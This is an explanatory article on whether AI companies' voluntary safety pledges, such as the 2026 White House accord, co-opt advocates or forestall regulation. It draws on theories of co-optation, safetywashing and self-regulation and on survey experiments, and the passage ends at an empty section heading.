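# AI companies' safety pledges and the suspicion that they co-opt advocates and forestall regulation

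## What is suspected, and of whom

Since at least 2015, companies that build advanced AI have made public promises about safety. They have published policies, signed commitments with governments and, in 2026, called for their own industry to slow down. No law required most of these promises when the companies made them. Many people who campaign for limits on AI suspect the promises co-opt their movement and reduce the pressure for binding rules. Others think the companies mean what they say, that the promises help bring about laws, or that the companies want regulation because it would hurt smaller rivals.

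A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. President Donald Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page text on September 29, 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length its four layers of control for each company: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Rozen and Alper (2026), in *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*, found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator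 for the US committee that screens foreign investment noted that the signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The accord's closing lines are firmer, describing each company as "committed to doing this."

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of generative AI, read the accord as "We agree not to be regulated," in a post that Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes. Samuel Hammond of the conservative Foundation for American Innovation told Rozen and Alper that it was a shift toward acknowledging serious safety and security concerns. Both readings can draw on the accord's sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," which can be read as an opening for law or as a postponement with no date. The people involved also disagreed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,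 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start," while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The companies and their critics

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic under Amodei, OpenAI under Sam Altman and Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis make most of the disputed statements. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models, and Nvidia sells the chips used to train them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have played down fears of runaway AI, as AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted, while Amodei, Altman and Musk called in September 2026 for safety measures to catch up. Hassabis had already proposed a US-led standards body resembling the Financial Industry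 Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerages police themselves under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September.

A lot of money is at stake. In the week of the accord, a leaked prospectus showed Anthropic heading for a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, according to Basu. Investors may reward speed, but customers and officials may reward a reputation for care, so an outsider cannot tell from a commercial motive alone whether a given promise is hollow.

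The advocates, people and groups outside the labs who campaign for limits on AI, want different things. Some, such as the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, worry mainly about human extinction. The center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026), reported the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. These advocates share much of their vocabulary with the labs, so it is harder to tell an ally from an opponent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing to its own disadvantage. He still considers its best practice "woefully inadequate," and argues that a company racing to set a good example also draws its rivals into the race to build superintelligence.

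Advocates who focus on present harms often object to talk of extinction. After the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that speculation about superintelligence draws attention away from documented harms and rights violations. He also argued that the labs' in-house safety methods have little to do with safety engineering as the nuclear and aviation industries practice it. If he is right, a lab could keep all its promises about rogue superintelligence without reducing the harms that concern him. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media concentrate on what chatbots do to minors and press for specific statutes.

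Some of the labs' harshest critics want less regulation. Critics accuse Anthropic of engineering regulation as well as preventing it. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this line convenient for people who want AI to move faster. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging the government to regulate them came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse," according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

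### Five kinds of safety statement

A safety pledge is any public promise to limit risk that a lab or its leader makes without being required to by law. Pledges differ in how much they bind the company, and some safety statements contain no pledge.

Mission statements are the loosest pledges. The description that accompanies Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents Anthropic as "dedicated to building AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and safe." A statement like that has no date or threshold, so it is hard to show that the company has broken it.

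A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at each level of model capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other labs followed. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a company with such a policy tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and uses the results to set the model's risk level. If the risk is too high, the company promises to hold the model back until it has adequate safeguards. The company can also rewrite the policy. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended this looseness. He argued that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so labs should publish rough commitments early, notice what fails and revise, much as they do with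 products. He suggested that critics worry less about missing rigor and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions they list.

The White House accord is a commitment to a government, as were the more detailed voluntary commitments that seven companies gave the Biden administration in July 2023.

OpenAI called for regulation in its blueprint for a federal framework, published on June 2, 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's "reverse federalism," a plan to codify recent and pending state laws, and notes that Altman was meeting congressional leaders the same week. A call for regulation need not promise anything about the company's own conduct. It is tested when a legislature takes up a bill and the company has to support it, oppose it or stay quiet.

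The best-known call to slow down is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safeguards can keep up; Amodei said it does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps, and only the first is a pledge. Anthropic would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access, whether or not anyone else did. The other two steps, limits on the pace across companies in democratic countries and then an understanding with authoritarian governments, depend on others. TechRadar pointed out at the time that no company had named a model that would be delayed as a result.

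Employees of the labs have also spoken for themselves, asking the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signers when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171.

The main events in order:

- December 2015: Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit that is to benefit humanity.
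- July 2023: Seven companies give the Biden administration voluntary safety commitments.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which requires large labs to publish safety frameworks.
- January 2026: OpenAI and Common Sense Media join forces on a California ballot measure about children and AI.
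- July 28, 2026: More than 1,100 lab employees ask Washington for the means to pace AI.
- September 12, 2026: Amodei calls on the industry to slow down.
- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- November 30, 2026: Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

### Four terms for what critics suspect

Critics use several words for the harm that safety statements might do, often interchangeably. The cases in the table are invented.

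| Term | Meaning | A case that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Co-optation | Absorbing critics, or their language and demands, in a way that reduces their opposition without granting what they asked for | A lab gives a campaign's leaders seats on an advisory board, and the campaign stops asking for a moratorium |
| Safetywashing | Presenting work or promises as safety when they do little to reduce the risk in question | A lab advertises a large safety team that has no say over releases |
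| Forestalling | Voluntary action by companies that lowers the demand for a law or its chance of passing | Legislators drop an audit bill because the labs have hired auditors on their own |
| Regulatory capture | Regulation, or its absence, that serves the regulated industry over the public | A law demands paperwork that only the largest labs can afford and that catches few dangers |

A promise that reduces risk is not safetywashing, but it can still forestall a law that would have reduced the risk further. Co-optation requires influencing the critics, while forestalling can succeed even if every campaigner stays as angry as before, as long as enough legislators lose interest. Forestalling also differs from federal pre-emption, in which a national law stops US states from making or enforcing their own laws.

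A lab that hopes to forestall a bill wants it to fail, while a lab seeking regulatory capture may want the bill to pass in a form that suits it. Forestalling can also come first and capture later. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post on the White House accord, argued that the signers already run all four layers of control. If Congress later codified those layers, the signers would have written rules that they already met, and smaller developers would pay to catch up. Ordinary lobbying can also produce capture without any pledge.

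"Safetywashing" comes from "greenwashing," the environmentalists' word for misleading displays of ecological virtue. Scholl proposed the term in *Safetywashing* (2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI and extinction write. His example was the oil company Chevron, which he says spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions advertising it. He also discussed the hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. He guessed that the signs probably help the environment slightly and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. A commenter recalled often hearing the term among people working on AI ethics in 2018, so Scholl may have coined it a second time.

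A forum post of January 2023, *Beware safety-washing*, defined the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. Its forms include choosing the most convenient idea of safety and publicizing a safety team that has little power. The author's most pointed worry was that a company that already wins approval for its safety label has less reason to do the expensive work needed to justify it. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 research paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, uses the word more narrowly, for safety benchmarks that mostly track general capability and so make more capable models appear safer.

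### Intent, function and effect

Arguments about safety pledges often treat three claims as one, though each could be true without the others. The claims are that company leaders are insincere, that pledges reduce the pressure for regulation whatever the leaders intend, and that laws came later or were weaker as a result.

Sacks makes the claim about intent when he calls Anthropic's warnings fear-mongering. Albergotti, who cites long experience of weighing corporate claims, judged that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it." Relevant evidence would include internal messages, testimony from former employees, private lobbying that contradicts a public position, and voluntary sacrifices by a company. The audience for a statement matters too. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," Basu reported. According to a hostile Tech Trenches blog post,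 *Same Song, New Ticker*, the prospectus also disclosed that the company had put off training a new model for more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker* nonetheless accepts that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The warning of catastrophe is weaker evidence of sincerity, since companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

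The claim about function could be true even if every leader is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but rejects his plan. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Evaluators whom a lab admits voluntarily would either earn as much as its engineers, paid by funders with a stake in the company, or earn far less and eventually apply for a job there. Amodei's sincerity would not help if the public mistook this arrangement for oversight.

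Researchers can test the claim about function by showing a pledge to some people and not to others, then asking both groups how much regulation they want. They can also track whether campaign groups drop a demand or raise it after a pledge. A single poll settles little, because it can't show how worried people would have been without the pledges. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that Rozen and Alper cite found that three-quarters of Americans worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, which is a lot of worry after years of pledges.

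Effect is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires knowing what legislators would otherwise have done. The useful evidence is in the history of actual bills: how requirements changed between the draft and the final law, what reasons legislators and governors gave for their votes and vetoes, and how places with similar politics but different pledges compare. The White House accord shows the difficulty. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, has called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress introduced bills with mandatory safeguards. That looks like forestalling, but Washington might have passed nothing anyway. Trump had dismissed the need for new rules well before the accord, and earlier on the day of the signing he promised that he would "never stifle" AI, AP reported.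 California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products that same month.

A pledge might even speed up legislation. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that putting the measures into law is the only way to ensure widespread compliance. When labs hire auditors voluntarily, a legislature may see that as a reason to wait, or as a tested practice that it can make compulsory.

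## How a voluntary pledge could weaken a campaign or delay a law, in theory

The word co-optation entered sociology with Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor region of the American South. The agency had powerful enemies, and its leaders promised to work through local institutions. In practice they handed much of the farm program to the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby of mostly better-off farmers. These allies defended the TVA but also changed it. It sided with them against other New Deal agencies that were trying to help poor tenant farmers, and it retreated from a policy of keeping protective strips of public land around its reservoirs.

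Selznick defined co-optation as bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence. In what he called formal co-optation, the organization gives outsiders visible positions and some of the responsibility but keeps the power. In informal co-optation, it gives some real power, usually out of public view, to a group strong enough to hurt it. According to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), Selznick's book inspired scholars to study organizations as sites of political struggle among interest groups.

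An AI lab that put campaigners on an advisory council without a vote would be practicing formal co-optation. A lab that hired its critics and let them hold up a release would be closer to the informal kind, and the critics might change the lab as the farm lobby changed the TVA. People who suspect the labs usually assume that influence runs only from lab to critic. The lab employees who asked Washington in July 2026 for the means to pace AI are a partial counterexample. Working at a lab had not stopped them from wanting government involvement, but their request may also have suited their employers.

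### Recognition without results

William Gamson looked at co-optation from the campaigners' side in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which followed 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, a review of the research, quotes Gamson's two measures of success. One was whether a group's opponents accepted it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests." The other was whether the people it spoke for gained "new advantages" during the campaign or afterward. Combining them gives four outcomes:

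| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Preemption | Collapse |

(Preemption here means that opponents concede something while refusing to deal with the group. It has nothing to do with federal pre-emption of state law.)

In Gamson's terms, invitations to summits and meetings with chief executives count as acceptance. It is harder to say whether a safety pledge counts as a new advantage. If it reduces a risk that the campaigners care about, they have gained something even without a law. If it doesn't, and the company has started calling them valued partners, they have acceptance without new advantages, which Gamson calls co-optation.

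Gamson defined co-optation clearly but did little to explain when it happens. Giugni points out that Gamson hardly used the four outcomes in his statistics, which mostly treated acceptance and new advantages separately. Gamson did find that groups did better if they pursued a single issue, had a centralized organization and avoided splitting into factions. Later researchers reanalyzed his data with better methods, and two teams confirmed that unity helped. This suggests that a pledge could weaken a campaign without co-opting anyone, by satisfying some campaigners, infuriating others and setting them against each other.

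The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalyzed Gamson's data in 1980 and found that a group's organization and tactics had no effect on whether it succeeded, and that the timing of success depended on broad national crises. If the same holds for AI, a disaster or a political upheaval would matter much more than whether the labs had divided their critics. Other critics of Gamson argued that it is hard to attribute an outcome to a group's own actions, which is also true for AI. When a lab adopts a safeguard, campaigners may have forced it to, or it may have planned to do so anyway.

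### The cost of campaigning

Campaigners might also drop a demand for a simpler reason, which is that winning no longer seems worth the effort. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned this idea into an economic model. Their subject was pollution, but the reasoning applies to any industry that fears a law. Events happen in this order:

1. Companies decide how far to restrain themselves.
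2. Citizens see what the companies have done and decide whether to organize, which costs them time and money.
3. If citizens organize, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. If they don't, only the voluntary restraint remains.

Companies can foresee that citizens will campaign for a law only if it would improve on the existing situation by more than the campaign costs. Voluntary restraint improves the existing situation, so a law would add less. Maxwell and colleagues compare citizens entering politics to a rival that established companies can deter from entering a market.

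In a simplified version, L is what the law is worth to citizens, P is what they believe the pledge is worth, and C is the cost of campaigning. If we assume for now that a campaign always succeeds, citizens campaign when L − P is greater than C, so a pledge they believe is worth L − C is just enough to stop them.

Suppose the law is worth 100 to citizens and campaigning for it costs them 70. Without a pledge, they campaign and come out 30 ahead. If a company makes a pledge that they believe is worth 40, the law would add only 60 to that. This is less than the cost of campaigning, so nobody campaigns.

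| | Do citizens campaign? | What they end up with |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | Yes | 100 − 70 = 30 |
| Pledge believed to be worth 40, really worth 40 | No | 40 |
| Pledge believed to be worth 40, really worth 10 | No | 10 |

If the pledge is as good as it looks, the company has forestalled a law but left citizens 10 better off than if they had fought for the law and won. If the pledge is really worth 10, citizens are 20 worse off than if they had campaigned, and they may not find out for years. Whether the suspicion about AI companies is justified therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can verify the pledges and whether the companies keep them.

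Even a kept pledge can leave some people worse off than a law would have, because most people who benefit from a law never campaign for it. Suppose the law would be worth another 100 to the rest of the public, who would pay none of the cost. If they get a pledge worth 40 to them instead, they are 60 worse off than under the law. The campaigners have good reason to stop, even though the public as a whole would have been better off if they had continued.

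Doubt about a pledge's value protects citizens to some extent. Suppose they know the pledge will turn out to be worth either 40 or 10. If they think the chances are even, they value it at 25, so the law would add 75, and they campaign. To stop them, the company has to persuade them that the better outcome has at least a two-thirds chance. Independent auditors could help it do that. Verification makes a pledge more likely to forestall a law, but it also makes citizens less likely to regret giving up the law.

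A pledge can also get worse after the campaign has ended. If a company rewrites its safety framework and citizens notice that the pledge's benefit has fallen from 40 to 10, a law would add 90 and would again be worth fighting for at the old cost of 70. But volunteers have moved on and donors have lost interest, so if restarting the campaign costs 95, nobody will do it.

The model also implies that companies should promise more when their opponents are stronger. If campaigning costs more than 100, nobody will campaign and a company need not promise anything. At a cost of 70 it needs a pledge worth 30, and at a cost of 20 it needs one worth 80 and may prefer to accept the law. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies released less when membership in conservation groups rose, which the researchers took as a sign that regulation was more likely.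 This is evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law, but it doesn't show that their restraint prevented one, which depends on how citizens and officials react. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested those reactions with experiments and found that modest voluntary programs reduced demand for stricter rules.

Real campaigns often fail, which reduces the pledge needed to forestall them. If a campaign has only an 80% chance of winning, a pledge worth 12.5 is enough to stop it, compared with 30 if the campaign were certain to win. A company that lobbies to lower those chances can therefore stop the campaign with a smaller pledge, which gives companies a reason to combine lobbying and pledges.

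An even smaller pledge can stop a campaign if it splits the coalition. Suppose one group worries about extinction and another about present harms. The law is worth 50 to each, and they share the campaign's cost of 70 equally, so each expects to gain 15. A company then makes a pledge about rogue superintelligence that is worth 20 to the first group and nothing to the second. The law would now add only 30 for the first group, less than its share of 35, so that group drops out. The second group won't bear the full cost of 70 for a law worth 50 to it, so the campaign ends and the second group gets nothing. If the groups had acted as one, stopping the campaign would have required a pledge worth 30. The second group could still save the campaign by offering to cover 45 of the 70, if the two groups trust each other enough to make such a deal.

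None of this shows that a company volunteered in order to stop a law. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon noted another explanation for voluntary environmental measures, which is that pollution may be a sign of waste, so cutting it also cuts costs. A lab that tests its models for dangerous behavior may likewise catch faults that would have driven away business customers. The testing would pay for itself, and could still forestall a law if it reassured legislators.

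### When a regulator is ready to act

Citizens in the model above decide once whether to campaign, but in real disputes each side can wait for the other to give up. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models this with a company that can restrain itself, activists who can boycott it and, in some versions, a regulator that can impose a rule. The model includes a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides keep taking losses until one yields.

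In Egorov and Harstad's model, a company that faces no active regulator restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, and its contest with activists helps them and hurts the company. If a regulator is active, the company restrains itself to avoid public regulation, and the contest instead hurts activists and helps the company.

The effect reverses because it depends on what activists would get without the concession. If no regulator is going to act, they would get nothing, so any concession is a gain, but if a rule is on its way, a concession may replace something better. Self-regulation saves the administrative cost of public rules, but it leads to delay. An official who thinks a company might soon fix a problem itself has a reason to wait, and the problem continues in the meantime.

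In their 2015 working paper, Egorov and Harstad reported that a boycott makes self-regulation more likely if there is no regulator, and public regulation more likely if there is one. If so, activists would do better to keep up the pressure than to accept a promise when a regulator is ready to act.

The United States contains both settings. When the companies signed the White House accord, federal policy on frontier AI still relied on voluntary commitments, while California had already passed laws. A pledge could therefore help advocates at the federal level but hurt those in California, and the company cannot limit its effects to one place. A pledge also becomes more suspicious as a law gets closer to passing. By this reasoning, advocates should judge a pledge against what they could have won instead at the time.

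Egorov and Harstad say that their predictions fit a broad pattern of more activism and self-regulation in the US and more public regulation in Europe, but differences in legal tradition and party politics could produce the same pattern. Their model also assumes that activists can use a tactic that costs the company money every day. AI campaigners rely more on publicity and legislatures, so the results apply to them only to the extent that bad publicity drives away a lab's customers, recruits or investors.

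### Pledges that help to bring about a law

The companies described so far volunteer because they fear regulation. In *A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (2008), the economist Vincenzo Denicolò considered a company that welcomes regulation. Governments often don't know what a rule would cost, and companies have a reason to exaggerate. A company that does more than the law requires, at its own expense, shows that the cost is bearable. The government may respond by tightening the law for everyone. The company can gain from this if its rivals would find the stricter standard harder to meet.

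A voluntary safeguard could lead to a law by showing officials that the rule would cost less than they feared. Suppose a rule would bring public benefits worth 100, and officials think it is equally likely to cost 20 or 200. The expected cost is 110, so they don't pass it. Then a lab adopts the safeguard voluntarily. Officials reason that no company would have done so at a cost of 200, conclude that the true cost is 20, and pass the rule.

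A voluntary step signals low costs only if it would have been too expensive for a company with high costs. Anyone can promise to test models carefully, so the promise alone reveals little about cost. A lab that has run the tests for years and still released competitive models has given much stronger evidence that its costs are low. Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, and two years later California required large labs to publish theirs. Denicolò's model would predict that order, but the order doesn't prove that Anthropic's framework led to the law.

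A company can also want a law simply because it would burden competitors, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. If complying costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a lab that takes in $10 billion and 40% for a start-up that takes in $50 million.

Such a company needs allies with better motives. The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists," after the American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed the legal shops, and they never had to meet the Baptists.

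The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading labs as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that people in the industry may share their concerns, but argues that the laws would still favor established companies. Labs might want such laws, it says, because they may fear something harsher if they stay out of the process and because they face strong competition. By its account, leadership in AI had alternated among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices had fallen by roughly 80% since 2023.

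The R Street Institute makes a stronger case that leading labs have a motive to use regulation against smaller developers than that they have planned to do so. It names no rule that a leading lab shaped to burden smaller developers. Whether a law could burden them also depends on its design. California's SB 53 applies to large labs, so it cannot burden a start-up until the start-up grows, though it could still inconvenience a large rival that had no safety framework.

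In the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, companies that profit from a rule rely on advocates who campaign for it on moral grounds. A lab that wants regulation to raise its rivals' costs therefore has a use for a vocal safety movement, but one that wants to forestall a law would prefer that advocates campaign less.

A company might also want the law to stay weak so that its good behavior stands out. The economists de Bettignies and Robinson describe companies that keep part of the value created when they let socially responsible employees correct social ills. In some settings, such a company does best by lobbying for inefficient rules and then profiting as a "good citizen" under them. Whether society gains overall depends on the costs of political capture.

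The idea fits frontier labs well because they compete hard for researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. A lab with a reputation for care can attract people who would refuse to work for its rivals, and it would lose that advantage if a law made every lab equally careful. Like Denicolò's company, this lab exceeds the standard, but it wants the standard left alone rather than raised. The two could make identical pledges, so observers could distinguish them only by how they act when a bill comes up.

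### Safety techniques as legal influence

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, extend the suspicion from promises to the technical work behind them. They start from a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu about how the designers of file-sharing networks tried to get around copyright law. Wu wrote that a company can reduce the burden of a law either by avoiding it or by getting it changed. A company can avoid a law by making violations harder to detect or by finding a substitute that the law doesn't cover. Wu thought of change mainly as lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that companies can also use technology to get a law changed.

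Yew and Judge's examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. For example, in 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertising with purchases in shops, and Google argued that neither side could see the other's personally identifiable information. Their examples of attempts to change the law come from AI safety, and include evaluations, open-source releases and alignment techniques. They compare the strategy to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that an approaching wildfire has no fuel left.

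The argument about evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, is the most developed. It describes a loop:

1. A lab adopts a safety framework and presents the tests behind it as rigorous. OpenAI calls its evaluations "science-backed," and Anthropic says that its own provide "strong evidence."
2. When a government considers a law, the labs stress how young the science is. Amodei wrote of California's SB 1047 in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."
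3. The companies pay for research to improve the science. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all contributed to the AI Safety Fund, and Meta has given universities grants for work on evaluations.
4. The research lends authority to the tests, and so to the voluntary frameworks that use them, while the law waits for the science to mature.

A pledge can weaken a campaign even if nobody believes it. In the earlier example, the law is worth 100 and the campaign costs 70. If legislators come to think that only company-run tests are practical, they may offer a law worth 60. The campaign would then cost more than the law is worth, even to citizens who think the pledges are worth nothing.

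The quotations that Yew and Judge collect show that the labs argued both that their tests are good enough to decide whether a model is safe to release and that such tests are not good enough to write into law. There is some tension between these arguments, but a company can revise an internal test within weeks, while a legislature may take years to correct a statute. Karnofsky's defense of rough early commitments depends on the same difference. In his sentence, Amodei also objects to prescriptive laws made too early, which leaves room for other laws or later ones. If timing was his concern, his support for legislation should have grown as the science improved. His statement in November 2026 that only law can ensure widespread compliance fits that reading, although what Anthropic does about specific bills is better evidence.

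Yew and Judge have clearer documentation on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software from its AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation. The final Act matches much of that request, exempting free and open-source systems except those that it classes as high-risk or subjects to certain other rules. But many researchers and nonprofits also wanted an exemption, so Google's influence is hard to isolate. The example is also weak evidence about safety pledges, because companies mostly defend open release as good for innovation, and some safety advocates think it increases the danger.

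The weakest argument concerns alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developers intend. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, AI systems check a model's outputs against written principles, with much less human feedback than other methods need. Yew and Judge worry that such automation hides the people whose labor AI depends on and blurs who is liable when something goes wrong. As evidence, they cite a claim in a European Parliament document that the technique "ensures" a model follows its rules. That trust looks misplaced, but they don't identify any law it weakened or any company that escaped liability because of it.

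A more general problem with the theory is that Yew and Judge deliberately set aside whether the techniques work. A test could count as anti-regulatory if a company mentions it to legislators, whether or not it detects dangerous models. Yet in the worked example, citizens gain 10 or lose 20 depending on whether the test works. The same technical work can also give legislators something to require, as the labs' safety frameworks did for SB 53.

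The theory is more useful when applied to who controls the tests. Yew and Judge note that the British government's AI institute often doesn't publish its evaluations or reveal whether companies acted on them, so the public can be reassured only by the fact that an evaluation took place. They also cite the credit-rating agencies, which had a reason to rate bonds generously because the issuing banks paid them. The R Street Institute, by contrast, offers rating agencies and insurers as models for private governance of AI, and expects those that give unreliable assurances to lose credibility and money. That penalty works only if customers discover bad ratings in time, and it would come too late if a catastrophe were the first evidence of one.

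If evaluations mainly serve to hold off regulation, labs can be expected to welcome voluntary evaluations and resist laws that let outsiders choose the tests, publish the results or punish a failure. A lab's support for giving outsiders all three powers would be hard to reconcile with this theory.

### What each theory predicts

The theories make different predictions about how campaigners, legislators and the companies themselves should behave after a pledge.

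| Theory | What should happen to the campaign | What should happen to the law | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selznick: co-optation | Critics who gain positions soften, though they may also change the company | Pressure for a law falls | Critics who join a lab keep demanding the same law |
| Gamson: acceptance without new advantages | Campaigners win meetings and recognition | Nothing that they asked for becomes law | Recognition comes with the safeguards they wanted |
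| Maxwell and colleagues: deterring a campaign | Campaigners stop once a pledge seems good enough | No law passes, and companies promise more as their opponents grow stronger | Campaigns stay just as strong after pledges that people believe |
| Egorov and Harstad: waiting | Campaigners gain if no regulator is ready to act, and lose if one is | A ready regulator delays | Pledges make no difference to how fast regulators move |
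| Denicolò: signaling low costs | Campaigners can point to a safeguard already in use | Legislators make that safeguard compulsory | Legislators treat the safeguard as a reason to do nothing |
| Raising rivals' costs | Leading labs benefit from a loud safety movement | Labs support laws that burden their rivals more | Leading labs oppose such laws |
| de Bettignies and Robinson: standing out under weak rules | People who care about safety go to work for the company | The company lobbies for poor rules and then exceeds them | The company supports a law that would make rivals match it |
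| Yew and Judge: techniques as influence | Debate shifts to technical questions on which the labs are the experts | Testing stays voluntary or under company control | Labs support compulsory outside tests with published results and penalties |

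## Experiments on whether voluntary restraint lowers demand for regulation

Several of these theories assume that people want less regulation once companies have restrained themselves. Malhotra and colleagues tested that assumption on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Their experiments concerned fish, insecticides and plastic packaging rather than AI, but they are the strongest evidence that a pledge can reduce demand for a law.

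### Tuna, insecticides and wind turbines

The researchers chose six proposals for strict federal rules. Five would have banned bluefin tuna, genetically modified food, neonicotinoid insecticides (which may harm bees), plastic food packaging, and wind turbines in places where they might kill birds. The sixth would have required new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon. Participants read a short case for and against a rule and said whether they supported it. Then they read about a voluntary program by the industry and answered again.

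The programs varied in breadth (how many companies joined) and depth (how much the companies did). In the tuna example, some participants read that all fishing companies had agreed to stay out of 40% of the waters where bluefin live, while others read 20%. In the narrow versions, half the companies made the promise and the rest did nothing. Each participant saw a broad and a narrow program for each issue. Answers were scored on a 100-point scale, with higher scores for stronger support for regulation.

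The researchers recruited two groups of activists. One consisted of members of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, its donors, and subscribers to its political alerts. The other had signed an online petition about climate change. The table shows how far support for regulation fell when every company in the industry joined the voluntary effort.

| Group | Support before hearing of a program | Fall after large steps | Fall after small steps |
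|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates (2,374 people) | 69 | 20 | 14 |
| Petition signers (1,722) | 76 | 18 | 11 |
| US public (1,708) | 50 | 10 to 11 | 10 to 11 |

When only half the companies joined, support among the Audubon affiliates fell by just 2 to 3 points.

Support for regulation fell further among the activists than among the public, although committed people might be expected to be the hardest to satisfy. A broad program with large steps reduced the Audubon affiliates' support from 69 to 49, about where the public had started. The activists started with more support to lose, but they also paid more attention to what the companies offered. Small steps reduced support by about a fifth among the Audubon affiliates and about a seventh among the petition signers, while the public's support fell by about a fifth whether the steps were large or small. An industry could apparently calm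 the public with a modest program, but would have to do more to satisfy a campaign's supporters.

These activists were mostly supporters rather than the staff who decide what a campaign demands. A group's leaders might keep asking for a ban after its members had lost interest. The leaders would then have fewer people to write to Congress or give money, which is how a pledge would weaken a campaign in the model by Maxwell and colleagues.

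### Officials and the last few holdouts

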